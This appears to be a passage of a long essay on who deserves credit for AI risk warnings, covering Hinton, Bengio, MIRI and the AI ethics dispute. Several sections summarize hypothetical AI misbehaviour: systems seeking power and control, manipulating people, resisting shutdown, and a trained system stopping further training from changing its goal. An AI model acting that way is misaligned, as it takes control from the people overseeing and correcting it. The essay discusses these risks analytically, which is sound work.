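However, Bostrom had already published the idea in *Superintelligence*, which listed being easy to copy and being able to share memories among the advantages a digital mind would have over a biological one. Hinton probably worked it out for himself, since he had spent decades on how brains and networks learn, and comparing the two was an obvious thing for him to do. He had been talking to Bostrom about AI by 2015, as the *New Yorker* reported at the time, and could have picked the idea up from him and forgotten where it came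 from, but there is no sign that he did.

Hinton doesn't claim to have recognized the risks early. "I was quite slow to understand some of the risks," he said on the podcast, adding that "other people recognized it 20 years ago". He did not name them, though in the same interview he credited John von Neumann and Alan Turing by name as early believers in neural networks. But he was speaking without notes, and he knows the history of his own field much better than that of AI safety.

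He also said that the media's habit of crediting a scientific advance to one person is almost always misleading, and that without him AI would have arrived only a week or two later (Zhao, 2025). He made an exception for figures such as Newton and Einstein, whose absence might have delayed science by decades.

If Hinton is right, having an idea first deserves little credit, since somebody else would soon have had it. He himself seems to have rediscovered Bostrom's point about digital minds without help. But this reasoning works best in a crowded field, and Good's idea was in print for about 35 years before anybody did much with it. The people who took it up were much harder to replace than a machine learning researcher in 2012, so their years of work deserve more credit than having an idea first.

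### Whom the pioneers cite

Five of the nine references in Bengio's essay on rogue AI are to people who had written about the dangers of advanced AI: Russell, Bostrom, Hendrycks, Roman Yampolskiy, and Stuart Armstrong with Xavier O'Rorke. That is a respectable number for a blog post, given that Bengio had only just begun to read seriously about the subject.

Bengio links to Wikipedia to support his statement that two decades of safety work suggest alignment is difficult. When he explains instrumental goals, he says that many people have studied them and that the safety literature contains many examples, but he names nobody. His reference list omits Omohundro and Yudkowsky, and includes Bostrom only for a 2019 paper on civilisation's vulnerability to new technology. Bengio mentions that paper because it discusses global surveillance, which he wants the world to avoid. The essay therefore shows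 Bostrom only as someone who has considered a worldwide dictatorship, and doesn't mention that he wrote the best-known book on superintelligence.

This was not necessarily a slight. Bengio was writing for newcomers to alignment, who would get more from an encyclopedia article than from a technical paper. But his essay did not name the people who had developed its core argument.

A year later, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio directed readers to the international report he was chairing and "the vast literature cited there" for references. He mentioned instrumental goals again without naming an author, but he did name Hinton for having "eloquently argued" that digital computation has advantages over the brain. Sociologists call this the Matthew effect, in which the most famous of several people who have had an idea tends to get the credit. Bengio surely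 meant no harm, since he had heard Hinton explain the argument and Hinton was an old friend.

In his 2025 talk he also praised the "amazing work" of Paul Christiano and colleagues on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it believes. Developers train language models to predict what a person would write, and people lie or deceive themselves, so a model can learn to give a plausible human answer even when it has the information to give a true one. He also discussed recent experiments by safety organisations, including Apollo, METR and Palisade Research. His 2025 paper on the same proposal cites earlier safety literature too.

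Bengio gave more credit as he read more. He tends to name people for a specific technical problem or experiment, and to treat the original argument for worrying about AI as shared knowledge that needs no citation. Scientists often do this with widely accepted ideas. It is unusual here only because the idea was still gaining acceptance, and some of the people who first argued for it were still being laughed at a few months earlier.

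Hinton made fewer such references in public. On the podcast he named Yudkowsky, but only as someone who is sure that AI will wipe everybody out. He put LeCun at the opposite end and called both positions extreme. At another event, reported in the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*, he advised students to work on AI safety and named Ilya Sutskever, Roger Grosse and David Duvenaud as top researchers who did. Sutskever had studied at the university and the other two taught there. The advice was sensible for Toronto students, who could talk to Grosse in person, but all three researchers had made their names in mainstream machine learning.

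Journalists who know the older literature also quote famous people. Introducing his interview with Bengio, Lovely explained that people who worry about AI mostly fear that it will come to see humans as an obstacle to its goals, rather than that it will become malicious. He illustrated this with Stephen Hawking's remark that someone building a hydroelectric dam may flood an anthill without hating ants. Yudkowsky had made the same point in 2008, writing that an AI that neither loves nor hates people may still have another use for their atoms, but Hawking's version is more vivid and Hawking is better known.

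### How much Yudkowsky's institute deserves

Safety researchers disagree more about MIRI than about Hinton and Bengio, and that argument was well under way before either man's warning. In 2022, the EA Forum post *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* described Yudkowsky's record of forecasting technological risks as "at best fairly mixed" and said he had some tendency to hold dramatic views with too much confidence. It found no strong reason to give his then-current views on AI a great deal of weight. But it also recommended reading his arguments, and said the risk from misaligned AI might deserve more attention than any other existential risk.

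The author granted that many people had moved closer to Yudkowsky's view, that this counted in his favour, and that Yudkowsky's writing had probably been a major contribution if it had moved people in the right direction. But it didn't follow that he had been a better forecaster than the people who moved. The author's example was someone in 2020 who gives a 50% chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. Russia then invades Ukraine, and most people raise their estimates, but to figures still closer to zero than to 50%. Their move towards the 50% estimate doesn't show that it was well judged.

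Hinton went from thinking the danger was remote to giving human extinction a 10 to 20% chance, while Yudkowsky thinks it is almost certain. Hinton's estimate has moved towards Yudkowsky's but is still closer to LeCun's. Yudkowsky may deserve credit for foreseeing Hinton's alarm, but Hinton doesn't share his conclusion.

One commenter who defended Yudkowsky was amazed that anybody could look at ten years of deep learning and see a victory for Robin Hanson, an economist who had debated Yudkowsky about how suddenly AI would overtake people. Another denied that Yudkowsky had dismissed neural networks, and remembered him saying only that there were many approaches to AI and that it wasn't clear which was promising. That is a reasonable defence of his judgement at the time, but it also means he can't take credit for seeing which kind of machine would become dangerous. Krueger did see this in 2012,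 having learned it from Hinton.

The quality of the institute's research is a separate question. *Big Picture AI Safety* interviewed 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024, and nine of them thought the field had relied too heavily on abstract arguments such as those in Yudkowsky's LessWrong essays and Bostrom's book. Alex Turner complained of "lots of trust in loose analogies", citing Bostrom's warning against aligning a powerful AI by reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a system for behaving well. Bostrom feared that the system would come to care only about the reward. Turner said that some systems might, but that the method doesn't make this inevitable.

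Jamie Bernardi's objection went further. He said the early writers had imagined a machine that reasons its way to general intelligence from first principles, whereas today's systems get their abilities from huge amounts of data. If one of them did seek power, he said, it might be because it had learned to from human writing, not because power is useful for almost any goal. If Bernardi is right, the early writers predicted the behaviour but gave the wrong reason for it. Bengio allowed for both explanations in his 2025 talk, saying that a system with any goal has a reason to preserve itself and that it may also pick up the wish to survive from human writing.

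Two of the 17 singled out MIRI for relying on idealised models of agents. Evan Hubinger, who later led alignment research at Anthropic, defended MIRI, arguing that when it did most of this work, there were no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on, so theory was the best anyone could do. He thought the best work was now all empirical, but that empirical work had "looked way less good three, four years ago".

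Hubinger persuasively defends the choice of method, but he doesn't show that the theory produced much. Outsiders can't easily judge this, partly because MIRI kept some of its results private for fear of helping companies build more powerful AI. Ajeya Cotra thought such researchers had been too secretive. A group may have good reasons to publish little, but it can't expect much credit for unpublished work. The interviews were also lopsided, as their author admitted, because many respondents criticised MIRI and none of the MIRI staff the author approached was available to answer.

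MIRI's best claim to credit is for its years of unrewarded work and for building a place where other people could discuss the problem. It also has a small, indirect claim to have influenced Bengio. In the Montreal email thread, Krueger quoted a paper by Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues on how to design a shutdown button that an intelligent system wouldn't resist. He also recommended a LessWrong page of interviews with AI researchers about risk. So some of MIRI's work reached Bengio's group around 2015, though nobody knows whether Bengio read it.

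### Who has complained

Very few long-time safety researchers have complained in public that Hinton or Bengio got credit that belonged to them. The most open complaint about credit is in a LessWrong post, *I want to bitch about the increase salience of AI risk*, by a user who goes by Nathan, and he mentions neither man. "I know it's unseemly," he began, before complaining that everyone was now noticing the risk and that he and his readers "will not get much thanks for our positions over the last 5 years". He didn't endorse the feeling and thought it was good that the public was catching on, but he wished someone would give him "a pat on the back". He also said he had always been less worried about AI than most people on the site.

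One reader joked that people first call you crazy, then ignore you, and then "say they knew it all along". The joke doesn't fit Hinton or Bengio, who have both said repeatedly that they did not know.

Another reply came from someone who had worried about AI since 1999 and had avoided any job that might speed up its development. "There's no acclaim for being this type of guy," this reader wrote, and thought this was unavoidable because nobody could measure the effect, which may have been zero or negative. The reader's rewards were an adult life spent among friends who cared about the same things, and the possibility that everyone gets to live. The reader is right about the measurement. It's hard to say how much Krueger influenced Bengio, even after years of argument and two acknowledgements, so it is hopeless to work out what one early member of a movement contributed.

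A less sympathetic reader praised Nathan but told him that effort wasn't enough. This reader argued that spreading a message takes skill, and that many people worried about AI sounded so hostile in public that they did more harm than good. On this view, people who worked for years without reward deserve credit for persuading others only if they actually did so.

Some long-time AI safety researchers were plainly delighted in May 2023, though others may silently resent Hinton and Bengio. The louder complaints about being overlooked came from AI ethics researchers, whose warnings were about different risks.

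Safety organisers' actions are easier to establish than their feelings, and they gave credit freely. Tegmark's Future of Life Institute had been working on the problem since 2014, but his invitation to sign the Statement put Hinton's and Bengio's names first. A position paper on managing AI risks, published in October 2023, listed Bengio and Hinton as its first two authors. Russell and Krueger, who had each been warning about AI for about a decade, were much further down the list. None of the organisers seems to have said outright that conceding credit was a strategy, but it was a good way to be heard.

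One critic, Brownell, did publicly recognise the organisers. In his investigation of the open letters, he described them as part of a "coordinated and well-funded global effort" to convince people of the danger. For someone who thinks the warnings are wrong, identifying who was behind them is a way to assign blame.

### Whether misplaced credit does harm

Misplaced credit could do harm beyond hurting people's feelings by changing who gets money, whose advice governments seek, or whom the public trusts.

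The weakest part of the case is the claim that safety groups lost money because Hinton and Bengio got the attention. Nobody appears to have shown that any group lost a grant for this reason. MIRI's critics had objected to its forecasts and research long before 2023, so a funder who turned it down after that could have done so because of those objections.

The effect on who advises governments is clearer. Governments turned to the famous scientists first. Bengio's report on AI safety has the backing of 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations, and draws on more than 70 experts. But attention to the pioneers also helped some of the people who had worked on AI safety before them. When Krueger testified to the Canadian parliamentary committee, he named both Hinton and Bengio as his teachers in his opening remarks. Being able to name them was useful, and a LessWrong writer with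 the same opinions but no university post would have found it harder to get invited.

Even so, politicians and the public still listen to the older group. Before Yudkowsky and Soares published their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, one of the two wrote in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that much of the advance praise came from people they had no prior relationship with, including some who had at first been quite sceptical. Publishers print only the praise they like, so the praise doesn't show how many people declined, but it does show that two MIRI authors could reach strangers without an introduction from Hinton or Bengio.

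Too much credit can also do harm. Someone who deserves credit for raising a problem may not be the best person to ask about it twenty years later. Four of the 17 experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* thought that people in the field were too ready to adopt the views of a few leaders, such as Yudkowsky, Christiano and Bostrom, instead of thinking for themselves. Turner called this "hero worship". If those leaders were wrong about something, the whole movement would be too, which Bernardi thought was more worrying now that the movement had a major voice in policy.

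Mistakes about who persuaded Bengio could mislead people who want to persuade others. A campaigner who hears that ChatGPT changed his mind may conclude that arguments are useless and that only an impressive enough machine will worry scientists. One who hears that Krueger changed it may send more students to argue with their professors. Bengio's own account doesn't support either plan on its own. By that account, Russell's arguments left him calm for about four years, and ChatGPT then alarmed him because he already knew them. That is a reason to explain the danger even to people who seem unmoved, although the evidence is one man's memory.

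The clearest harm is to trust. Some critics dismissed the Statement on AI Risk as publicity for the companies whose chief executives had signed it. That suspicion is easier to hold if the worry seems to have begun in 2023, or with Elon Musk. It is much harder to hold about people who were worried in 1999, when they had no chatbot to sell and were mostly laughed at. A newcomer replying to Nathan on LessWrong wrote that the fact that someone had been concerned before ChatGPT "really lent it a lot of credibility in my mind", and thanked him and everyone else who had kept talking despite the ridicule.

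## Anger that the pioneers came late and had built the technology

Nathan only wanted recognition for having worried early. A harsher complaint was that Hinton and Bengio had helped to create the danger and had spoken up only when they had little to lose by it. This complaint is separate from the question of who had the ideas first. Someone could give Hinton full credit for his warning and still be angry about the decades before it. The better Hinton had understood the danger, the more reason they would have to be angry.

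### "Too sweet"

The main evidence against Hinton is a 2015 conversation with Bostrom at the end of a conference at the Royal Society in London, where Hinton had given the keynote lecture. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) reports that Hinton said he didn't expect true AI for decades ("No sooner than 2070") and that he was "in the camp that is hopeless". When Bostrom asked whether he meant that AI would not be a cause for good, Hinton said political systems would use it to terrorise people. He believed agencies like the NSA were already trying to abuse similar technology. Bostrom then asked why he was doing the research, and Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". He was echoing Robert Oppenheimer, who said of the atomic bomb that when people see something "technically sweet" they go ahead and build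 it, and argue about what to do with it afterwards.

The remark about the hopeless camp may have been an answer to Bostrom's talk that day. An audience member had told Bostrom that people would have to work with a future AI, or for it, and might not be able to contain it. Bostrom replied that he was a little frustrated that some people thought the problem was hopeless and others thought it would solve itself, since either view meant that nobody needed to make an effort now.

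The reporter then asked Hinton whether people could control an AI. He said that was like asking whether a child can control its parents. He added that a baby can, because biology has wired its mother to respond, but that otherwise less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. The conversation ended when another scientist called everyone to drinks. Hinton made much the same point in 2023, when he compared people to a two-year-old choosing between peas and cauliflower.

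So Hinton can't say that nobody had raised the problem with him. His best defence is that he thought it was 55 years away. It is reasonable to put off worrying about something that distant, and he became alarmed when he stopped believing it was. But this defence applies only to the danger of machines escaping human control, not to the danger he mentioned first, governments using AI to terrorise people, which he thought had already started. The only reason he gave for continuing to work despite that was that the work was too interesting to give up.

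People remembered the exchange in 2023. In its article on Hinton's resignation, *The New York Times* reported that he used to paraphrase Oppenheimer when asked how he could work on something dangerous, and that he no longer did. A LessWrong reader quoted the conversation with Bostrom and the answer about children and parents, but took them as a sign of how far Hinton had come. The columnist Parmy Olson used the same quotation to argue that he had been worried for years and should have said so.

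Hinton had in fact said so to a reporter from one of the best-known magazines in the United States, and it seems to have made little difference. He made only a few remarks, at the end of a conference, and could have said much more. But the weak response suggests that his 2023 warnings got so much attention partly because so many people had just tried ChatGPT.

### Would somebody else have done it?

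Hinton told the *Times* that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have". A LessWrong commenter who admired his resignation wrote that Hinton was one of the few people who "definitely does not get to say" this.

Hinton's early career supports the commenter, because someone who keeps working on an unpopular idea for decades is harder to replace than someone who joins a crowded field. Hinton took up neural networks in 1972 as a graduate student in Edinburgh, when few researchers believed in them, and kept at it for forty years. In 2012 he and two students, Ilya Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky, built a network that learned to recognise objects in photographs, and Google bought their company for $44 million.

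The excuse is better for the later years. The New Yorker attributed deep learning's sudden success to the large collections of data and cheap video-game processors that had become available by 2012, and said there had been no profound theoretical breakthrough. Bengio and LeCun were also working on similar networks. Hinton later guessed that AI would have arrived only a week or two later without him. That is hard to believe about his whole career, but it could be roughly right about the last decade of it, and if so, he has little to regret.

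In a comment on the EA Forum's post about the resignation, one reader recommended an essay that treats Leo Szilard and Daniel Ellsberg as cautionary tales about joining a race. Both men helped to build up an arsenal against a lead that didn't exist. Germany never came close to building the atomic bomb that Szilard feared. Ellsberg worked on nuclear war plans when American officials feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, but he learned in 1961 that it had only four.

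The comparison doesn't suit Hinton very well, because by his own account he was having fun rather than trying to beat anybody. It suits people who joined AI companies because they believed someone less careful would otherwise build the technology first. Many of those people came from effective altruism or the rationalist community, and their work helped make ChatGPT possible, as henryaj complained. That may be one reason so few long-time safety researchers publicly blamed Hinton for building the technology. Some of these researchers had funded the companies now building it, or had friends who worked there.

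### The people who had spoken earlier

The angriest reactions came from people outside the safety community. In the week Hinton resigned, Olson wrote in *Warnings from AI's 'godfather' should have come sooner* that his concerns made sense but would have done more good several years earlier, when researchers "who didn't have retirement to fall back on" were giving the same warnings.

Olson relied mainly on Meredith Whittaker, a former research manager at Google who now runs the messaging app Signal. After helping to organise a walkout of 20,000 Google employees in 2018, Whittaker had to spend thousands of dollars on lawyers, and she eventually resigned. Two years after the walkout, Google pushed out Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its research on AI ethics, though it maintained that Gebru had resigned. They had worked on a paper about the risks of large language models, including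 racial and gender bias, environmental costs and the difficulty of understanding how the models work. Whittaker resented the glowing portraits of Hinton, because people with much less power had taken "real personal risks" while they still worked at the company.

Hinton worked at Google throughout these disputes. Olson asked him why he had not spoken up earlier, and he declined to answer. She thought he was only partly right that Google had "acted very responsibly". The company had closed its facial recognition business over fears of misuse and had held back a powerful language model, LaMDA, for two years while it worked on safety and bias. But she did not think a company with a history of stifling internal criticism could call itself responsible.

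Olson suggested that Hinton's fame might have protected him from retaliation. If so, it would also have protected him in 2020, when he already had his Turing Award. Critics usually charge that he waited until it was safe to speak, but it may have been fairly safe for him all along, which would make his silence harder to excuse.

Hinton made things worse on CNN the day after the news of his resignation, when he said that the concerns of people like Gebru were not as "existentially serious" as machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. Most safety researchers would have agreed with this ranking, because a takeover could kill everyone. Their recorded reaction was mostly about how the remark would look. The LessWrong reader who questioned Kaj Sotala's ellipsis feared "carnage" if the remark seemed harsher than it was, but didn't object to the remark itself.

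But the ranking did not answer Whittaker's complaint that Hinton had not stood by colleagues when the company punished them. He could have defended them while thinking their concerns were smaller than his own. He also had a selfish reason to do so, because a company that can force out people who publish about bias in language models can do the same to people who publish about losing control of those models. For the same reason, even safety researchers who cared only about extinction had a stake in what happened to Gebru.

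The complaint applies much less to Bengio. Lovely introduced him as someone who had spent years on AI ethics and the immediate harms of AI, and who considered ethics versus safety a false choice.

### Häggström on the quarrel between the two fields

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has worked on AI risk for over a decade, writes in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) that he had expected to describe two camps that accused each other equally of stealing attention. When he looked at what they had written, he found that calls for the other side to be quiet came "overwhelmingly from the AI ethics camp". Whittaker, for example, had dismissed extinction risk as a "ghost story". From the safety side he found little more than an occasional snide remark by Yudkowsky and comparisons like Hinton's.

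In one such comparison, Hinton told *Rolling Stone* that being replaced by smarter machines was a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination, but that bias and discrimination were happening now and people needed to confront them urgently. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres quoted the sentence in a 2024 paper but left out its last 14 words, which were about urgency. Häggström calls this cut malicious. It was certainly misleading, though even the full sentence treats Gebru's subject, bias and discrimination, as the less serious threat.

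Häggström also asks whether attention to extinction takes attention away from present harms. It must if the total attention to AI's dangers is fixed. But if talk of extinction makes people care more about AI in general, some of that concern may spread to bias and privacy, and both fields could gain. He cites two early studies, neither of them conclusive. Grunewald looked at several measures of attention and funding after the open letters of spring 2023 and found that AI ethics had clearly gained over the rest of the year, though many other things happening then might explain it. In an experiment by Friedrich, people who had first read about AI safety concerns were more willing to support action on the problems AI ethicists study.

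This is a good answer to the claim that Hinton's warning hurt AI ethics. The asymmetry Häggström found is weaker evidence of which side behaved better. In 2023, the safety researchers had the attention of newspapers and governments, so they had no need to ask anyone else to step aside. Häggström says openly that he mostly sympathizes with the safety side, and his speculations about why AI ethicists dismiss extinction are less fair than the rest of the essay. He suggests, for instance, that people who begin every talk by joking about the Terminator films may come to believe their own joke. An AI ethicist could just as easily speculate about why mathematicians enjoy thinking about superintelligence. He also doesn't discuss whether Hinton should have defended Gebru.

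He wants the two fields to join forces against people who would like AI companies to race ahead without restraint. Scott Alexander made the same appeal in December 2022, arguing that people who want less racist AI and people who don't want AI to kill them have the same problem, because the companies can't control what they build. Torres rejects this alliance, arguing that safety researchers share their intellectual roots with the people who want to race and will join them as soon as they think alignment is solved. Häggström once found this absurd but now thinks it has some merit, because the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the Statement on AI Risk and went on racing.

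### Whether to welcome people who come late

The usual argument for being kind to latecomers is that scientists who are starting to doubt their work may keep quiet if they see a colleague admit his doubts and get a newspaper column asking why he hadn't done so sooner. Such reproach also tends to fall on the wrong people. Olson wrote about Hinton, who had spoken, rather than the many senior researchers who were still saying nothing.

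There is a little evidence that a late warning can encourage others. On the day of the news, Catherine Olsson, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, tweeted that she often thought about when she would quit the company or leave AI altogether. "I can already tell this move will influence me," she wrote. Olson, who quotes the tweet, hoped Hinton's example would inspire researchers at other companies. She thought many of them had resigned themselves to the idea that nobody could stop the technology. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan had told her that week that "the cat is out of the bag".

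The argument for accountability is also about the example set for other scientists. If nobody minds when a warning comes late, an ambitious scientist does best to build the technology, collect the prizes and the salary, and express regret at the end of a career. Whittaker, Gebru and Mitchell suffered for speaking early while Hinton received admiring profiles, and a young researcher who compared them would learn to delay any warning.

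Which argument is better depends on why a scientist is silent. Some are already worried but stay silent to keep their jobs, and reproaching latecomers gives them a reason to speak sooner. Others see no danger, so they have nothing to warn about, and reproach only makes it more embarrassing for them to change their minds later.

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Bengio admitted that he had minimised the arguments of colleagues who thought they were building something unsafe. He said he had fallen into motivated reasoning, "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could continue work he loved. He told himself that the risks, if real, were remote, and that other people would find a fix in time.

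Expecting to answer for his work one day might have made Bengio look at the arguments earlier. But he says he couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm, and the threat of public blame would have made that even harder. His students in Montreal were polite and persistent, and that didn't work quickly either, so it isn't clear that kindness would have been enough.

On this reasoning, people should mostly forgive Hinton for being slow about superintelligence, because he seems to have sincerely believed it was half a century away. His silence about his colleagues at Google is harder to forgive, because he didn't need a forecast to see that Google was pushing out people who criticised its technology. People can also accept a warning while reproaching the person who gives it, as Olson did in a single column. The reproach evidently didn't silence Hinton, who kept giving interviews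 for years afterwards.

### Bengio asks others to leave

In the same October article, Bengio, who had once resisted his own students' worries, now asked safety-minded people to quit the leading AI companies. He addressed his letter to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He wondered whether the world would be better off if he and his colleagues had listened to the people who warned them much earlier. That is about the closest he has come to apologizing to the early researchers.

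A month earlier, Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic over fears that AI could cause human extinction. Bengio quoted Coxon's description of colleagues who had accepted that the race was happening and thought the best they could do was concentrate on making their own work as safe as possible. Bengio argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicted with their main aim of releasing the next model. He rejected the claim that the United States must reach self-improving AI before China, and each company's claim that only it would use such AI morally. He wrote that no country or company was prepared to build it safely.

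He was gentle with the people he was addressing. He said he wasn't judging those who stayed, and that they had real reasons to, since employees have far more information and resources than the public. He asked them to reflect honestly on whether they wanted to be part of the effort. He wrote like someone who believed in welcoming latecomers and remembered having once avoided the question himself.

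Bengio also had something to gain, since the letter was partly a job advertisement, though that doesn't make his argument wrong. In 2025 he had founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. He wrote that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work, and told his readers that it lacked time "and people like you".

Direct public replies from long-time safety researchers are hard to find, but many had already taken a position. The safety community had argued for years about whether to work with the leading AI companies, and Bengio was joining those on the outside. On the EA Forum, *Several promising software engineers have asked me* had said that helping these companies' research could be "one of the gravest mistakes a person can make". It warned that people who planned to do only safety work there misunderstood the companies'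 priorities and incentives. *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* argued that the decision shouldn't be left to individuals, because one resignation changes little, while a whole community would notice that something was wrong if careers organisations such as 80,000 Hours stopped recommending these jobs.

Some insiders thought they could speak out without leaving. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that when Coxon resigned, some of his important colleagues kept their jobs but publicly agreed that the companies might be heading for disaster. Evan Hubinger, who had defended MIRI's theoretical research and now led alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, but judged that current models posed little danger. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in *Anthropic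 Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that public attention surged after Coxon's post, helped by company heads who were also calling for a slowdown.

Others had already left, including Joe Benton, who explained in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety, because falling behind is too damaging. He didn't think Anthropic was much better than OpenAI in this respect, and thought it was partly luck that Anthropic hadn't had an equally severe incident. He was moving to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the safety of the companies' systems. His choice weakens one of the reasons for staying that Bengio had conceded, since an outside evaluator can also learn a good deal about the models.

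Safety researchers also disagreed about whether statements by AI company employees matter. In *safety researchers should take public stance*, a LessWrong discussion from before Bengio's letter, one participant called current AI development "completely insane" and supported a global ban or pause. Another doubted that a ban was the best plan, or that the main obstacle was people not knowing that some of the companies' safety staff wanted one. In a related exchange, someone argued that a company racing only because others were should say so plainly and ask governments to stop everyone, itself included. A sceptic replied that a few employees would make little difference when people like Hinton were already saying this and the chief executives were not.

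Bengio had heard two chief executives, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, give speeches very similar to his own at the UN Security Council the week before he wrote. He complained that they did not act as though they had a choice.

The LessWrong commenter's question about Hinton's "normal excuse" is also the hardest one for people who stay at AI companies to work on safety. They can say they do no harm by being there, because the company would build its models without them. But if the company can replace them that easily, it can presumably also replace the good they do. To justify staying, they need to believe that their help in building AI is easy to replace and their safety work is not. That may be true of someone like Hubinger, because few people have his experience of alignment research. It is much less likely to be true of an engineer whose safety work also makes the next model easier to sell.

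## Whether the newcomers' version replaced the older arguments

When Bengio wrote to researchers at the AI companies in October 2026, he had been warning the public about AI risk for more than three years, often reaching people who would never read LessWrong. Someone who learns about the danger from him or Hinton may never read Bostrom or Yudkowsky. If Hinton's and Bengio's better-known version of the argument leaves out a step that the early researchers thought essential, most of the public will never hear of that step.

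The newcomers' version has replaced the older arguments only if most people now hear that version and it has lost something that matters. Simpler wording alone doesn't count as a loss. When Hinton talks about robots that adopt the subgoal of getting more power, he restates Omohundro's 2008 argument in simpler words, and anyone who understands Hinton has understood Omohundro. An omission is worse because it leaves listeners without an answer to some obvious objection. A distortion leaves them believing something the early researchers think is false, such as that the danger comes from machines that hate people.

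### What Bengio's essay left out

Readers can easily check whether Bengio's May 2023 essay on rogue AI left out parts of the older arguments, because he numbered his steps. From his hypotheses about brains and computers, he concludes that engineers could build a superintelligent system with its own goals (Claim 1). Such a system would be potentially rogue unless those goals strictly included human well-being (Claim 2). Since nobody knows how to guarantee such goals, he concludes that somebody could build a rogue system (Claim 3). Bengio stresses the word "could" and concedes that harm is possible but not certain.

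He then described how it might happen, starting with "genocidal humans" who build a rogue AI on purpose. He thought this was the fastest route and the simplest to understand. He even recommended less inequality and worldwide mental health care, partly so that fewer people would want to destroy humanity. He discussed goals that nobody intended second, although Yudkowsky and Bostrom had written mostly about those.

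One LessWrong reader felt that inner misalignment was "sort of missing". In Bengio's climate example, an AI designs a deadly virus because its instructions did not make clear what counted as harm. Another reader thought the omission mattered because language models had given them some hope that AI would understand what people meant without being told, so the harder problem might be getting it to care.

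The same reader disagreed with Bengio about wireheading, in which a system learns to get its reward by cheating and then aims only to keep receiving it. The reader expected training to produce a system with a goal other than the reward. Once the system understood its situation, it would have a reason to stop further training from changing that goal. The two also interpreted evolution differently. Evolution gave people pleasures that used to help them survive and have children, and people now often pursue those pleasures for their own sake. Bengio treats this as a badly chosen reward, while alignment researchers more often treat it as a process that selected for one thing and produced creatures that want another.

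Someone defended Bengio by saying that inner misalignment falls under "we don't know how to make aligned AI", and that a longer list of problems would have spoiled the essay as an introduction. This is logically sound, because Claim 3 requires only that nobody can guarantee safe goals, whatever the reason. But the reason matters a great deal to anyone who wants to fix the problem. A reader who blames unclear instructions will try to write clearer ones, which would not fix inner misalignment.

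The missing idea was also a later addition to the older case. Yudkowsky's early essays included stories about wishes that come true too literally, and people usually describe Bostrom's paperclip maximiser as a machine that does exactly what its makers asked. Bengio's virus example is the same kind of story. The distinction between outer alignment (choosing the right goal) and inner alignment (getting any chosen goal into the system) comes from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues.

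By August 2025, MIRI's *The Problem*, a new introduction to its case, called inner alignment "the more fundamental issue". It argued that developers are so far from being able to give a superintelligence a goal of their choosing that they needn't worry yet about choosing the wrong one. One critic of MIRI complained that the old stories about wishes had been quietly forgotten once language models turned out to be helpful genies. In this respect Bengio had repeated the older argument rather than replaced it, in an early form that MIRI was leaving behind.

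A reader on the EA Forum said that Bengio's argument had a different gap, because it showed that somebody could build a rogue AI but not that the AI would win. By the time one existed, people might have other very capable AIs to help them fight it. The reader called this the most common objection from sceptics who accepted that human-level AI was likely, and suggested several ways to answer it. Alignment might be so difficult that nobody had a trustworthy AI to defend them. Careful people might hold back from building powerful systems while reckless people did not. Or destruction might be easier than defence. If an AI with an IQ of 200 could destroy the world and only one with an IQ of 300 could protect it, the attackers would have a long head start. Another reader pointed out that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith had included the missing step in his version of the argument.

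This omission is more serious than the first, because catastrophe doesn't follow without the missing step. But the LessWrong reader who welcomed Bengio's warning that rogue AIs could appear even after safe ones exist had an idea that helps fill the gap. People might be able to build a dangerous superintelligence before they can build a safe one, because a safe system has to preserve complicated human values each time it improves itself, while a dangerous one can have any convenient goal.

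Bengio has since revised a few words of the essay. In the copy a reader pasted into LessWrong in May 2023, he treats loss of control and existential risk as the same thing, but in the version on his own site he calls loss of control "an important case" of existential risk. The changes make the essay more accurate but don't fill either gap.

| Question | Bengio's essay, May 2023 | MIRI's introduction, August 2025 |
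|---|---|---|
| Why would machines surpass people? | They can copy themselves, pool what the copies learn and read the whole internet | They are faster, have more memory and can redesign themselves |
| Where would dangerous goals come from? | Malicious people, unclear instructions, unplanned subgoals and competition | Mainly training, which produces goals that nobody chose |
| Why would a machine seek control? | Control helps it achieve many goals | Power and resources help it achieve most goals |
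| How likely is catastrophe? | It could happen | Over 90% likely unless governments act aggressively |
| What should governments do? | Ban powerful autonomous systems as a start, and slow risky research | Halt development |

The largest difference is in how likely Bengio and MIRI think catastrophe is. Bengio left out MIRI's near-certainty because he never shared it, not to spare his readers.

### Hinton's shorter version

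Hinton's argument is easier to remember than Bengio's but leaves out more. Fortune (2023) reported that he told an audience at MIT, in the week he left Google, that humanity's survival is threatened when "smart things can outsmart us". He added that the machines would have learned to manipulate people "by reading all the novels that ever were and everything Machiavelli ...".

Hinton's two main points depend on each other. A machine might want control because it would help with other goals, and might get it by being more intelligent than people. When he says only that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones, critics can reply that clever people don't run the world, so intelligence need not bring any wish to dominate. The early researchers answered this with the orthogonality thesis, the idea that a system can be extremely intelligent and still have almost any goal. Such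 a system could seek power without enjoying it, because power would help it get something else it wants.

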